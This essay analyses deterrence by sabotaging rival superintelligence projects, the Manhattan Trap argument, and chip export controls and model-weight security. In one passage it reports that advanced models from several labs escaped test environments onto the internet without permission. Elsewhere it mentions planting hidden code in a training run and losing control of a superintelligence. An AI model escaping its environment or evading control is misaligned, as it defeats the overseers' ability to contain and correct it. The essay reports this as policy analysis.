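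A worried state would begin with espionage, to find out what its rival was building. It might then secretly interfere with the model's training, for example by slipping errors into the software. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb them. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, writes that China might also hire American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, assassinate leading researchers, or even explode a nuclear weapon high above the United States to ruin electronics across the continent. He thinks the more extreme steps are much less likely.

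Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose several measures to keep sabotage from escalating. Governments would tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular acts. Companies would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Rivals would also get some view into the data centres, so a country could show that it was running an ordinary AI business.

In one respect, a threat of sabotage is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation. Successful sabotage would remove the danger that prompted it, whereas a country that has already lost its cities gains nothing by destroying the enemy's. But enforcing MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, requires a state to attack first, in peacetime and based on a forecast.

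Much of MAIM is also what Schelling called compellence, because companies in both countries already release more capable models every few months and a government that invoked MAIM would be telling them to stop.

### When does sabotage pay?

Let *s* be the chance that sabotage succeeds, *q* the chance that the rival's project would otherwise bring dominance, *L* the saboteur's loss if it does, and *C* the cost of attacking. Sabotage pays when

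*s* × *q* × *L* > *C*

If *s* is 0.5, *L* is 100 and *C* is 20, the threat is credible only if *q* exceeds 0.4. Nobody can observe *q*, so two Chinese analysts could study the same satellite pictures and stolen documents, estimate it at 0.3 and 0.5, and give opposite advice. American leaders would then have to guess which analyst the Chinese government believed.

The cost is almost as uncertain, because most of it comes from the risk of war. Suppose the operation costs 5 and a major war would cost 500. *C* is then 20 if the chance of war is 3 per cent, and 50 if it is 9 per cent. At 50, sabotage is not worthwhile even if the project is certain to bring dominance.

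The table keeps *L* at 100 and shows how the answer changes with the type of attack. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Attack | Chance of success | Cost | *q* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 50% | 20 | 40% |
| Covert cyberattack | 10% | 2 | 20% |
| Missile strike | 80% | 60 | 75% |
| The first attack, against a well-protected project | 20% | 20 | 100% |

A covert cyberattack can be worthwhile even when the saboteur is only moderately afraid, but the threat of one does little to discourage the target. If American leaders value dominance at 100 and think their project has an even chance of achieving it, the project is worth 50 to them. A cyberattack with a one in ten chance of stopping it would reduce that to 45, so they would probably carry on. A missile strike might change their minds, but China would have to be very frightened to risk one. MAIM could therefore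 lead to a lot of minor sabotage without stopping the race.

### Can rivals see a dangerous project?

Large data centres are hard to hide. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think that a rival could follow a superintelligence project through its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' activity. Delaney adds that American companies probably can't stop Chinese spies from tracking their technical progress.

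Knowing what the chips are doing is harder, since the same building can serve paying customers one week and train a new model the next. Knowing what the new model will make possible is harder still. Delaney points out that spies can report on current work but can't predict the effects of an unprecedented technology. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If these people are wrong, China might not recognise the danger even with good information about American laboratories.

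MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that any plan to stop AI by force assumes outsiders can detect some level of progress and interrupt it in time to prevent AI smarter than humans. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that studies the dangers of such AI. In 2023 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that countries agree to halt frontier development and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement. His plan relies on the same assumption as MAIM, but it would at least give everyone a common rule, whereas under MAIM each government decides for itself when a project has become too dangerous.

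Delaney answers that progress has been fairly steady, and that a transition lasting months or years would give China time to notice. He concedes that a large algorithmic breakthrough could take China by surprise. CNAS is less confident that there will be anything definite to notice, because AGI's arrival may be neither sudden nor observable.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks this uncertainty is the main danger. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, she argues that states are most likely to misjudge each other during a long, ambiguous period before AGI, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies in the same volume that racing makes companies cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness,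 but a government that expects AI to bring dominance has strong reasons to keep its best results secret.

### Can they agree on a red line?

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack crosses a clear red line. The most obvious candidate for a red line in AI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. But this happens by degrees, so nobody can say exactly when a company crosses the line. METR already attributes most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, though with great uncertainty.

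The leader can take advantage of this. Delaney describes how the United States might add chips and lengthen its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seems worth a war.

His survey of the debate, which draws on both Hendrycks and Khoja and their critics, also gives two answers to this objection. The first is that vague threats can deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew none ever would. The second is that a state can show what it won't tolerate by starting with minor sabotage, which leaves time to negotiate before anyone fires a missile.

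Both answers are somewhat persuasive, but an aircraft crossing a border shows up on radar, and both sides know roughly where the border is. Minor sabotage is also a poor warning if it looks like an accident. A company whose training run fails may blame its own software. To make the failure a warning, China has to admit responsibility and risk retaliation.

Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that if the line is drawn more precisely, an opponent can safely come right up to it, when a vaguer threat might have kept the opponent further away. Leaders also dislike promises that take away their freedom to decide. Brundage would link the threat of force to agreed safety standards, so that a country would know which rule it had broken, but governments would first have to agree on the standards.

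### Can sabotage buy enough time?

Delaney counts China's sabotage as effective if it delays American AI by at least six months. Six months is nearly all of the recent American lead, so such a delay could matter a great deal to a country close behind.

The growth of computing power gives a rough idea of how much damage such a delay would require. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every nine months, in line with the recent growth in sales. If an attack destroys a share *f* of the stock and deliveries continue as before, the time needed to recover is

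9 × log₂(1 + *f*) months

Destroying a tenth of the chips would set the country back a little over a month. To set it back six months, the attacker would have to destroy about 59 per cent of them. Even if the attacker destroyed all of them, new deliveries would make up the loss in nine months.

The real delay could be longer, because new chips also need buildings and electricity, and an attacker could hit the chip factories too. A single company's project might depend on a few sites. Delaney thinks computing power is concentrated enough to be relatively easy to sabotage. Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it difficult to attack effectively. They may both be right, since disrupting one training run is much easier than holding back a whole country.

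Sabotage also leaves engineers with their knowledge of the methods and any copies of the weights they keep elsewhere. The United States might continue development in hardened underground data centres, or spread the training of one model across many sites. Delaney replies that this would take money and time, and that China could catch up in the meantime.

China might get better results by making the Americans distrust their own model. It could plant hidden code in a training run, or merely say that it had. The Pentagon would then hesitate to use the model for anything important, even if the code did not exist. This would take far fewer resources than destroying half of America's chips. But the bluff would work only if American engineers could not prove the model had no hidden code, and only until they trained another one.

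### Can they avoid a wider war?

Nuclear powers have so far avoided major direct wars with each other, and Delaney expects fear of escalation to make China cautious. Sabotage could stay limited, mainly because much of it, unlike a missile attack, would be hard to trace. But this also weakens threats of retaliation.

A threat to retaliate in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race. Mueller compares such a state to a chess player who gladly gives up a rook to take the opponent's queen. If China destroyed the leading American data centres and lost its own in return, it might be better off. To deter China, the United States would have to threaten something worse, which would bring the two countries closer to the war both wanted to avoid.

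The measures meant to make MAIM safer can also make attacks more tempting. If companies put their data centres in the desert, an attack kills fewer people and is less likely to start a war, so the attacker risks less. Governments that want to discourage an attack may do the opposite. Mueller mentions placing likely targets near civilians as one way to make the threat of retaliation more believable.

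Cybersecurity presents a similar conflict. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should want companies to stop short of the strictest security, so that rivals can see the companies' work and sabotage it without bombs. But anyone who can get in to sabotage a model may also be able to steal it, and a company could hardly leave an opening that only Chinese intelligence could use.

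### How likely is it to work?

Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three claims and gives each a probability. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be left almost powerless if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would sabotage American AI effectively enough to delay it by six months, and, if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims hold.

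The same figures imply about a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. The United States might rebuild and continue the race, or it might fight. For every three cases in which MAIM works, there would be two with one of these outcomes. Delaney offers the figures as personal estimates, and the three claims affect one another. For example, China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to fight back.

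China may also not want to stop American AI. Delaney and Mueller both point out that China could let American companies do the expensive work first and then copy or steal the results. Sabotage would interfere with that. Russia has more reason to consider sabotage because it has little chance of competing in AI itself.

### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

The leading country may not be able to avoid all this by promising not to abuse its power. The study of preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects its rival to be stronger later, explains why. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight, since war does damage to both sides and there is usually some settlement both would prefer. One of his answers was that a rising state cannot commit itself today to how it will behave once it is stronger.

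Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning it and loses 10 in the war, so each can expect 40. An even split would be better for both. But one country is about to build AI that will cut its rival's chance of winning to 5 per cent. The rival would then expect to lose more from a war than it gained, so the country with the AI could leave it with nothing. That country may promise to leave its rival 45, which would be better for both than fighting now. Nobody could enforce the promise later, though, so the rival may decide to fight while it can still expect 40.

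Robert Powell, another political scientist, showed why the size and speed of the shift matter. If the weaker country's chance of winning falls only from 50 to 45 per cent, the share it can expect falls from 40 per cent to no less than 35, and its rival can make up the missing 5 points with a concession now. If its expected share drops from 40 per cent to zero, the rival would have to give up something very valuable that it could never take back. When one side is about to gain overwhelming power, no such concession may exist.

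Delaney finds it hard to imagine any step the United States could take beforehand that would still bind it once it had a decisive advantage. One idea he considers is to train American AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block the creation of any AI without the same rule. But China would have to trust that the rule worked and that the Americans had no secret model without it. Delaney also notes that a dominant United States might leave China alone because fighting it would still be expensive. That is a reason for hope, but Chinese leaders who relied on it would be risking their country's independence.

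The logic applies only if AI would shift power this far. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that it probably won't, because nuclear deterrence would survive. He therefore sees no reason for panic or preventive strikes. If he is right, *q* in the sabotage model might be 0.1, and an attack that costs 20 would bring an expected benefit of only 5. The danger that MAIM is supposed to prevent would be small, and the threat of sabotage would have little credibility.

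However, leaders act on what they believe. Mueller notes that Japan started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly desperate if they expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI. Like Lalwani, he advises against exaggerating AI's military power. Such exaggeration may be difficult to avoid when AI companies attract investors by making large claims.

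### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would bring a decisive lead has a strong reason not to race for it. They assume, without trying to show it, that superintelligence would bring such a lead and that governments know this, because calls for a new Manhattan Project rest on those assumptions.

If superintelligence could defeat any army, rivals would see an American project to build it as a threat to their existence and might attack it. Its makers would also be more likely to lose control of the system. A lead can become decisive only if AI improves very quickly, which leaves little time to test safety methods, and the system would by assumption be stronger than the armed forces that might have to stop it. Even if the Americans kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow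 citizens, and could use it to end the democracy the project was meant to protect.

Secrecy can't easily protect the project from its rivals. If spies can get in, rivals will copy the project and the lead will disappear, but if they can't, rivals may conclude that only force will stop it. The project might avoid an attack if China expected to win the race itself, but then the race would be very close, and the Americans would have no spare time for safety.

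Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. In a trust dilemma, it prefers to hold back if its rival does too, and races only because it expects the rival to race. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Let *h* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is better when

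10*h* > 2*h* + (1 − *h*)

which is true if *h* is more than one in nine. On these numbers, even a little trust is enough.

The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that value is 9 instead of 2, a country needs to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. If it is 12, racing is always better and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A leader who is confident of controlling the AI and winning quickly will choose a high value, which no one can disprove in advance.

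Katzke and Futerman show how fear can push even a cautious government into the race. Suppose American leaders think there is a 10 per cent chance that their superintelligence would escape control and threaten human survival. They also think that if they hold back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, an outcome they consider equally bad for the United States. They will then build it, because holding back seems more dangerous. If a way to check on China cut that 20 per cent to 5, they would hold back.

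The argument is strong against people who want a race in order to win military dominance, but it applies less to a government that wants cheaper medicine and a larger economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary AI business, so countries could give up one and keep the other. But today the same companies use the same chips for commercial models and for their most ambitious research, and a rival may not be able to tell when commercial work has turned into a superintelligence project.

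### Data centres as targets in 2026

During its war with the United States, Iran hit Amazon Web Services data centres in the Gulf with missiles. The strikes knocked some American military systems offline, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. They show that a state without frontier AI can disrupt the computers that run it. They are weaker evidence for MAIM, because Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop a bid for superintelligence.

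The Gulf is also easier to reach than Texas or Inner Mongolia. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* points out that the United States and China will keep most of their data centres at home, which gives them some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks. It warns that a large part of an economy could come to depend on a few dozen very large sites.

In an August CNAS report on superpowers and AGI, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, considered how the United States might stop China if China made a surprise breakthrough. He suggested that the United States might sabotage China's systems from inside or by cyberattack, which he thought "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He called bombing the final and most dangerous option. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* quotes his observation that conventional munitions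 can destroy data centres.

The CNAS recommendations are more cautious than headlines such as TechRadar's, which made this sound like a call for war. CNAS asks the government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene, to track China's progress, and to prepare to copy or steal AGI if China gets it first. Stokes also wants the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to work out what intelligence they would need to justify an attack. According to a Chinese-language news report from September, he admits that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organised to steal technical secrets. The United States would therefore have trouble meeting the first requirement of MAIM, seeing what its rival is doing.

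The Chinese reaction was angry. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an opinion piece in a state-run newspaper, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and said that China would not let the fantasy succeed. It did not say what China would do. It also did not treat the idea as a warning that China could heed by limiting its research. It had little reason to, since Stokes had not specified a limit or promised that China would be safe if it stayed within one.

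An opinion piece is weak evidence of what the Chinese government thinks, but the episode suggests how a public threat under MAIM might sound to its target. William Hartung, an American defence analyst, told reporters that attacking data centres over what China might do with them later would be extremely reckless.

### Riding out the race

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose an alternative that doesn't rely on threatening a rival's AI. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and to develop ways to counter the new weapons that AI might give its rivals. They were inspired by developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry, in which a secure second strike let a country ride out an attack instead of firing at the first alarm. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster however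 AI develops, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

According to Mueller's chapter for Kreps and colleagues, companies could make their data centres more resilient by hardening or concealing them, defending them against missiles and hackers, keeping spare capacity in allied countries, and not depending on any single site. In the sabotage model, these measures reduce *s*, the chance that an attack succeeds. The last row of the table shows that if this chance falls from 50 to 20 per cent, an attack that costs 20 is no longer worthwhile at any level of fear.

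This conflicts with MAIM, which needs data centres to remain vulnerable. If China believed that American AI would soon be both dominant and impossible to sabotage, it might attack before the Americans finished protecting it. The other half of Frelinger and Mueller's strategy partly addresses this problem. If each side can counter the weapons the other's AI produces, neither has as much to fear from coming second. But their advice is for the United States, and American defences against Chinese weapons don't reassure China. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another essay from a RAND project, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, which would at least give China a reason to wait.

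Very cheap attacks remain a problem, as they are for any defence. An attack that costs 1 and has a 5 per cent chance of success is still worth making whenever *q* exceeds 20 per cent. Resilience is also expensive. The owner has to pay for it in advance, and it may be worth little if one weak point remains. Private companies own most of the American industry, and Mueller expects them to resist spending on spare sites and stricter security unless someone convinces them that an attack is a real possibility.

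## Can AI be controlled by restricting chips, models and access?

Governments unwilling to bomb data centres can still try to keep frontier AI from others by blocking chip sales, protecting model weights from theft and limiting who may use the models. The best-known precedent is nuclear non-proliferation, the effort to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. It depends on materials that are hard to make and can be counted, and AI has at most one such ingredient, chips.

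### How nuclear non-proliferation works

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while a bomb usually needs about 90 per cent. Reaching that level requires a plant full of centrifuges. Plutonium forms in reactors, and another specialised plant has to separate it from the used fuel. Few countries own such plants, so those that do can decide whom to supply.

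In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which countries would get nuclear technology if they agreed not to make weapons with it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made this a general bargain. Countries without the bomb promise not to acquire one and get access to peaceful nuclear technology, while the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards to check that countries without the bomb keep their promise. Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal the stores, install cameras and compare what they find with the records. They aim to detect the loss of as little as 8 kilograms of plutonium, which might be enough for one bomb.

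In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, but today there are nine. Secrecy does not explain the low number. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out that knowledge of how to build a bomb spread quickly and that about two dozen countries keep some ability to build one as a hedge.

A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, republished in Russian by the Azerbaijani news site Minval, questions whether the treaty deserves most of the credit. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes because the United States threatened to withdraw military support. Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes of Iraq and Syria. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined enough to build it anyway. On this account, control of materials made a bomb slower and more expensive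 to build, which left time for other kinds of pressure. The United States could pressure Taiwan because it protected Taiwan, but it has no such leverage over China.

### Which parts of AI match?

| Nuclear | AI | Where the match holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced chips | They are physical objects that few companies can make | Companies sell millions of them for ordinary business, and people can use them from another country |
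| Bomb designs | Model weights | A thief can copy them without removing the original | A design is useless without plutonium, but weights already contain the result of the training |
| Reactor fuel | Access to a model as an online service | The customer gets the benefit without the means of production, and the supplier can stop supplying | The same service can help an attacker, and customers can train their own models on its answers |

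Of the three, chips are the most like nuclear material. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who reject the nuclear model, acknowledge in AI Frontiers that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the production of the most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML makes. But the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same. If the computing power needed falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today will take about 370 in three years, even if the chips don't improve. A limit on chips therefore has to tighten every year to keep blocking the same capability.

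Model weights need more protection than a bomb design because a thief who has them can skip the hard work of training and needs only enough chips to run the model.

The main weakness of controlling access to a model is distillation, in which a customer trains its own model on the answers and can gain something more valuable than the service it paid for. Reactor fuel poses a similar problem because used fuel contains plutonium, so some suppliers require customers to send it back. A fuel supplier can weigh what comes back, but an AI company cannot see what customers do with its answers.

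### What are the controls for?

If AI is a source of power, controls are meant to preserve a lead. People who agree on that goal can still disagree about which chips to sell. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS argue that selling China Nvidia's H200, a powerful but no longer leading chip, threatens a key American advantage. President Trump said in November that restrictions should cover only the most advanced chips and that "selling the other chips is a good thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. The argument for these sales is that they earn money and keep foreign customers on American technology, while the argument against them is that they give a rival computing power it could not otherwise get.

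Someone who sees AI mainly as a danger to contain would instead want rules that also bind the country that writes them, because a stolen or uncontrollable American model is no safer than a Chinese one. These rules would concentrate on terrorists and criminals. The deterrence view leads to the same priority, because a government has cities and networks it fears losing, while a criminal gang may have nothing to threaten or may be impossible to locate. A state that relies on deterrence can therefore tolerate a rival government with frontier AI more easily than a gang with it.

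In the report *Red Lines*, Daniel Remler of CNAS wants policymakers to measure the absolute risks of AI systems rather than consider only who is ahead, although he applies the idea to Chinese systems.

Chip controls mostly hurt countries that want hundreds of thousands of chips for their companies and laboratories. They do less to stop a criminal who can attack a new browser release for $1,000, because that criminal needs very few chips and can rent them.

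### American chip controls in late 2026

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022. In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required export licences worldwide. Close allies would have had easy access, rivals almost none, and most other countries a quota. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that buyers who accepted security conditions would have received the best American models and the chips to train them. This offer was the closest the United States had come to an Atoms for Peace programme for AI. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

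In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China in return for a 25 per cent fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the terms. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, used to refuse such sales by default and now decides case by case. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received of the same chip. Exporters must also certify that the sales won't delay American orders, and an American laboratory must test the chips. Most of these conditions protect America's relative position, and the government's willingness to sell the chips for a fee suggests that it doesn't consider the chips themselves as dangerous as plutonium.

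According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and the US approved more than 879,000. That would be a large addition, since OpenAI roughly estimates that the whole United States has a little over five million. But few of the approved chips seem to have arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that an official told the committee in July that very few had shipped, and that Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

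Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips because data centres there could sell computing time to Chinese customers. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. That many chips have enough memory for about 40 copies of Kimi K3, one of the largest Chinese models, but are far too few to train a frontier model.

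The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres. A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. These chips would help it run a model for many customers, but not train a large one, because chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly.

Like nuclear safeguards, the November rule covers how technology is used after export. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that it can apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts using them for restricted customers. The seller must also find out how the data centre checks its customers, and Malaysia plans to make data centres there disclose their chip imports and power use. But according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its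 export control on model weights, and ended a programme that approved secure foreign data centres in advance. American policy now polices use more, as the nuclear system does, but offers countries less access to technology in return for accepting safeguards.

The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to say its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity and had supported a bill to give it that authority.

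Congress may soon go further. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to add three bills to the annual defence bill. None is law yet. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains what they would do. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over changes to export rules, and the Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track where their advanced chips are. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales and maintenance of chipmaking machines in China.

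### What have the controls achieved?

The controls have probably left China with fewer chips than it would otherwise have, and CNAS attributes China's deficit in computing power to them. Buyers' behaviour supports this, since companies would have little reason to rent computers in Malaysia or seek licences for 3.4 million chips if they could easily get enough at home. But licence applications are a weak measure of demand, because applicants may ask for more than they expect to get.

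A rough calculation gives the size of the delay. Suppose controls leave China with a third of the chips it would otherwise own, and that its stock doubles every nine months. It then reaches any given amount of compute about 14 months late, because

9 × log₂(3) ≈ 14

The delay in capability should be shorter, since Chinese companies can also use better algorithms and distillation. Gupta and Reddie (2026) note in *The LLM Mirage* that Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek's R1 were state-of-the-art models trained on chips that complied with the controls. The controls therefore did not keep Chinese companies from building strong models, but they may still have held those companies back, since nobody knows what they would have built with more chips.

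Smuggling is harder to measure. The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that was a major customer of Nvidia. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed helped provide restricted chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) values the company's deals with Nvidia at $12 billion and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. At an assumed $30,000 each, $12 billion would buy 400,000 chips, so diverting even a tenth of them would be significant, at 40,000 chips.

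Controls also help Chinese chipmakers. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from one of them, which then has more money to improve its chips. Chinese-made chips already have about two-fifths of China's market. People who favour selling American chips to China see this as the main drawback of the controls. But the Chinese government wants self-reliance in chips anyway, so renewed American sales might only slow the switch to Chinese chips while giving China more computing power.

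Egan and Michelle Nie of CNAS therefore want to restrict chipmaking machines as well as chips. Blocking the machines limits how many chips China can make for years, not just what it has today. This looks like the better way to preserve a long lead, but it depends on the Netherlands and Japan. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China, so the Dutch would be giving up a lot of money for an American strategy.

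Horowitz and Kahn think that export controls can only delay other countries, and that their value depends on how the controlling country uses the delay. A year could be enough to repair important software or to prepare an army for new weapons. The delay would be worth much less if that country just waited for others to catch up.

### Guarding models and limiting access

Chip controls don't stop someone from stealing a finished model, so the company that owns it also has to protect the weights. It can encrypt the file, limit how many employees may copy it, and run the model only on machines that block its export. It can also restrict how fast data leaves the building. The model's answers are short enough to send under such a limit, but its weights may take up 1.4 terabytes. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 16 days to send them out, which gives the security team time to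 notice. An employee with a portable drive could get around that limit, so the company needs physical security too.

A model becomes harder to secure as it becomes more popular, because a company with customers around the world needs copies in many data centres, each with its own staff. The export control on model weights that the US government has just repealed would have done little to prevent theft, because it governed legal exports and the government had never enforced it.

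To limit distillation, an AI company has to distinguish customers who are copying its model from those who just use it a lot. If it allows each account 1,000 exchanges a day, one account would need 27 years to collect 10 million exchanges, but a network of 1,000 accounts would need only ten days. So the company has to look for accounts that share payment details or ask suspiciously similar questions. It can also check customers' identities, or show them only a summary of the model's reasoning, which is less useful for training. These measures make copying slower and more expensive, but they also inconvenience honest customers, who may go to a competitor.

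Staged release means giving a new model first to a small group, such as the companies that repair important software, and later to everyone else. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. Nuclear policy offers little guidance on staged release because, as two experts quoted by Gibbons point out, the nuclear world has nothing comparable to releasing a powerful and improvable capability to the public.

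Defenders' head start lasts only until someone else releases an equally capable model. If an American company plans to wait ten months before release and a Chinese developer publishes similar weights after seven, defenders get only seven months. The United States could forbid American companies to use the Chinese model, but that would not stop a criminal from downloading it. To control access to dangerous capabilities for longer, the governments of all the countries with leading developers would have to cooperate.

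### Does AI have an equivalent of plutonium?

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the IAEA system is a poor model for controlling AI. They describe it as an export cartel whose members can withhold a material that others cannot get elsewhere. Restricting chips would be less effective because smugglers already move them, Chinese companies may eventually learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce how many a developer needs. And many states may not need the best models. If open models a few months behind the frontier are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, governments cannot restrict access by controlling a small group of companies.

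They would rather build on organisations that already set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. This approach suits medical software and aircraft autopilots, whose makers need permission to sell them. It is less useful against a government secretly building a cyberweapon or a gang that never seeks approval.

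A reader who says he worked on non-proliferation agreements in the 1970s and 1980s replied to Horowitz and Kahn that they exaggerate the difference. He argues that the world lost control of plutonium and uranium long ago, since nine countries now have the bomb. This is a fair reminder that a control system can be useful without being complete. But the bomb has spread very slowly, to nine countries in eighty years, whereas Chinese AI models trail American ones by about seven months.

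The *Foreign Affairs* essay doubts that AI incidents so far can sustain public support for strict controls. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported that advanced models got out of test environments and onto the internet without permission, which alarmed Washington but did no large-scale damage. Governments built the nuclear control system, by contrast, after Hiroshima had shown why it was needed. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. Domestic rules would at least apply to the country that holds the technology.

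Defenders of the nuclear model can reply that compute is still traceable. The Peace Research Center Prague considers it a more tangible target for governance than data or algorithms. Large data centres are also hard to hide.

Tracking individual chips looks feasible too. In March 2026 the semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking required by the Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia now plans to require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking technology.

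One way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it answers a signal. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal from a server in Singapore needs at least 17 milliseconds to reach a chip in Shenzhen and return. If the chip answers within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometres of the server. A slow answer proves less, because the network may be busy.

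Inspectors could also check a sample. If 5 per cent of a data centre's chips are missing, checking 60 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing. This works only if the owner can't borrow chips from another site before the visit. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training but quotes the bill, objects that, unlike nuclear safeguards, it doesn't require random or short-notice inspections. Inspections are also only one of several methods the Commerce Department could choose, and the bill gives it up to a year to require any of them.

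Tracking shows where a chip is but not what it is used for. A chip that stays in Malaysia can still train a model for a company in Beijing, so the November rule also requires checks on customers. American tracking requirements also do not cover chips that China designs and makes. Compute is therefore traceable enough to ration large projects for some years, but Horowitz and Kahn are right that it cannot support a lasting monopoly like the one they describe.

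### Military systems below the threshold

Many controls apply only above a certain amount of computing. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, set special requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Gupta and Reddie call the belief behind such thresholds a mirage because it assumes that a system's danger depends mainly on how much computing went into it.

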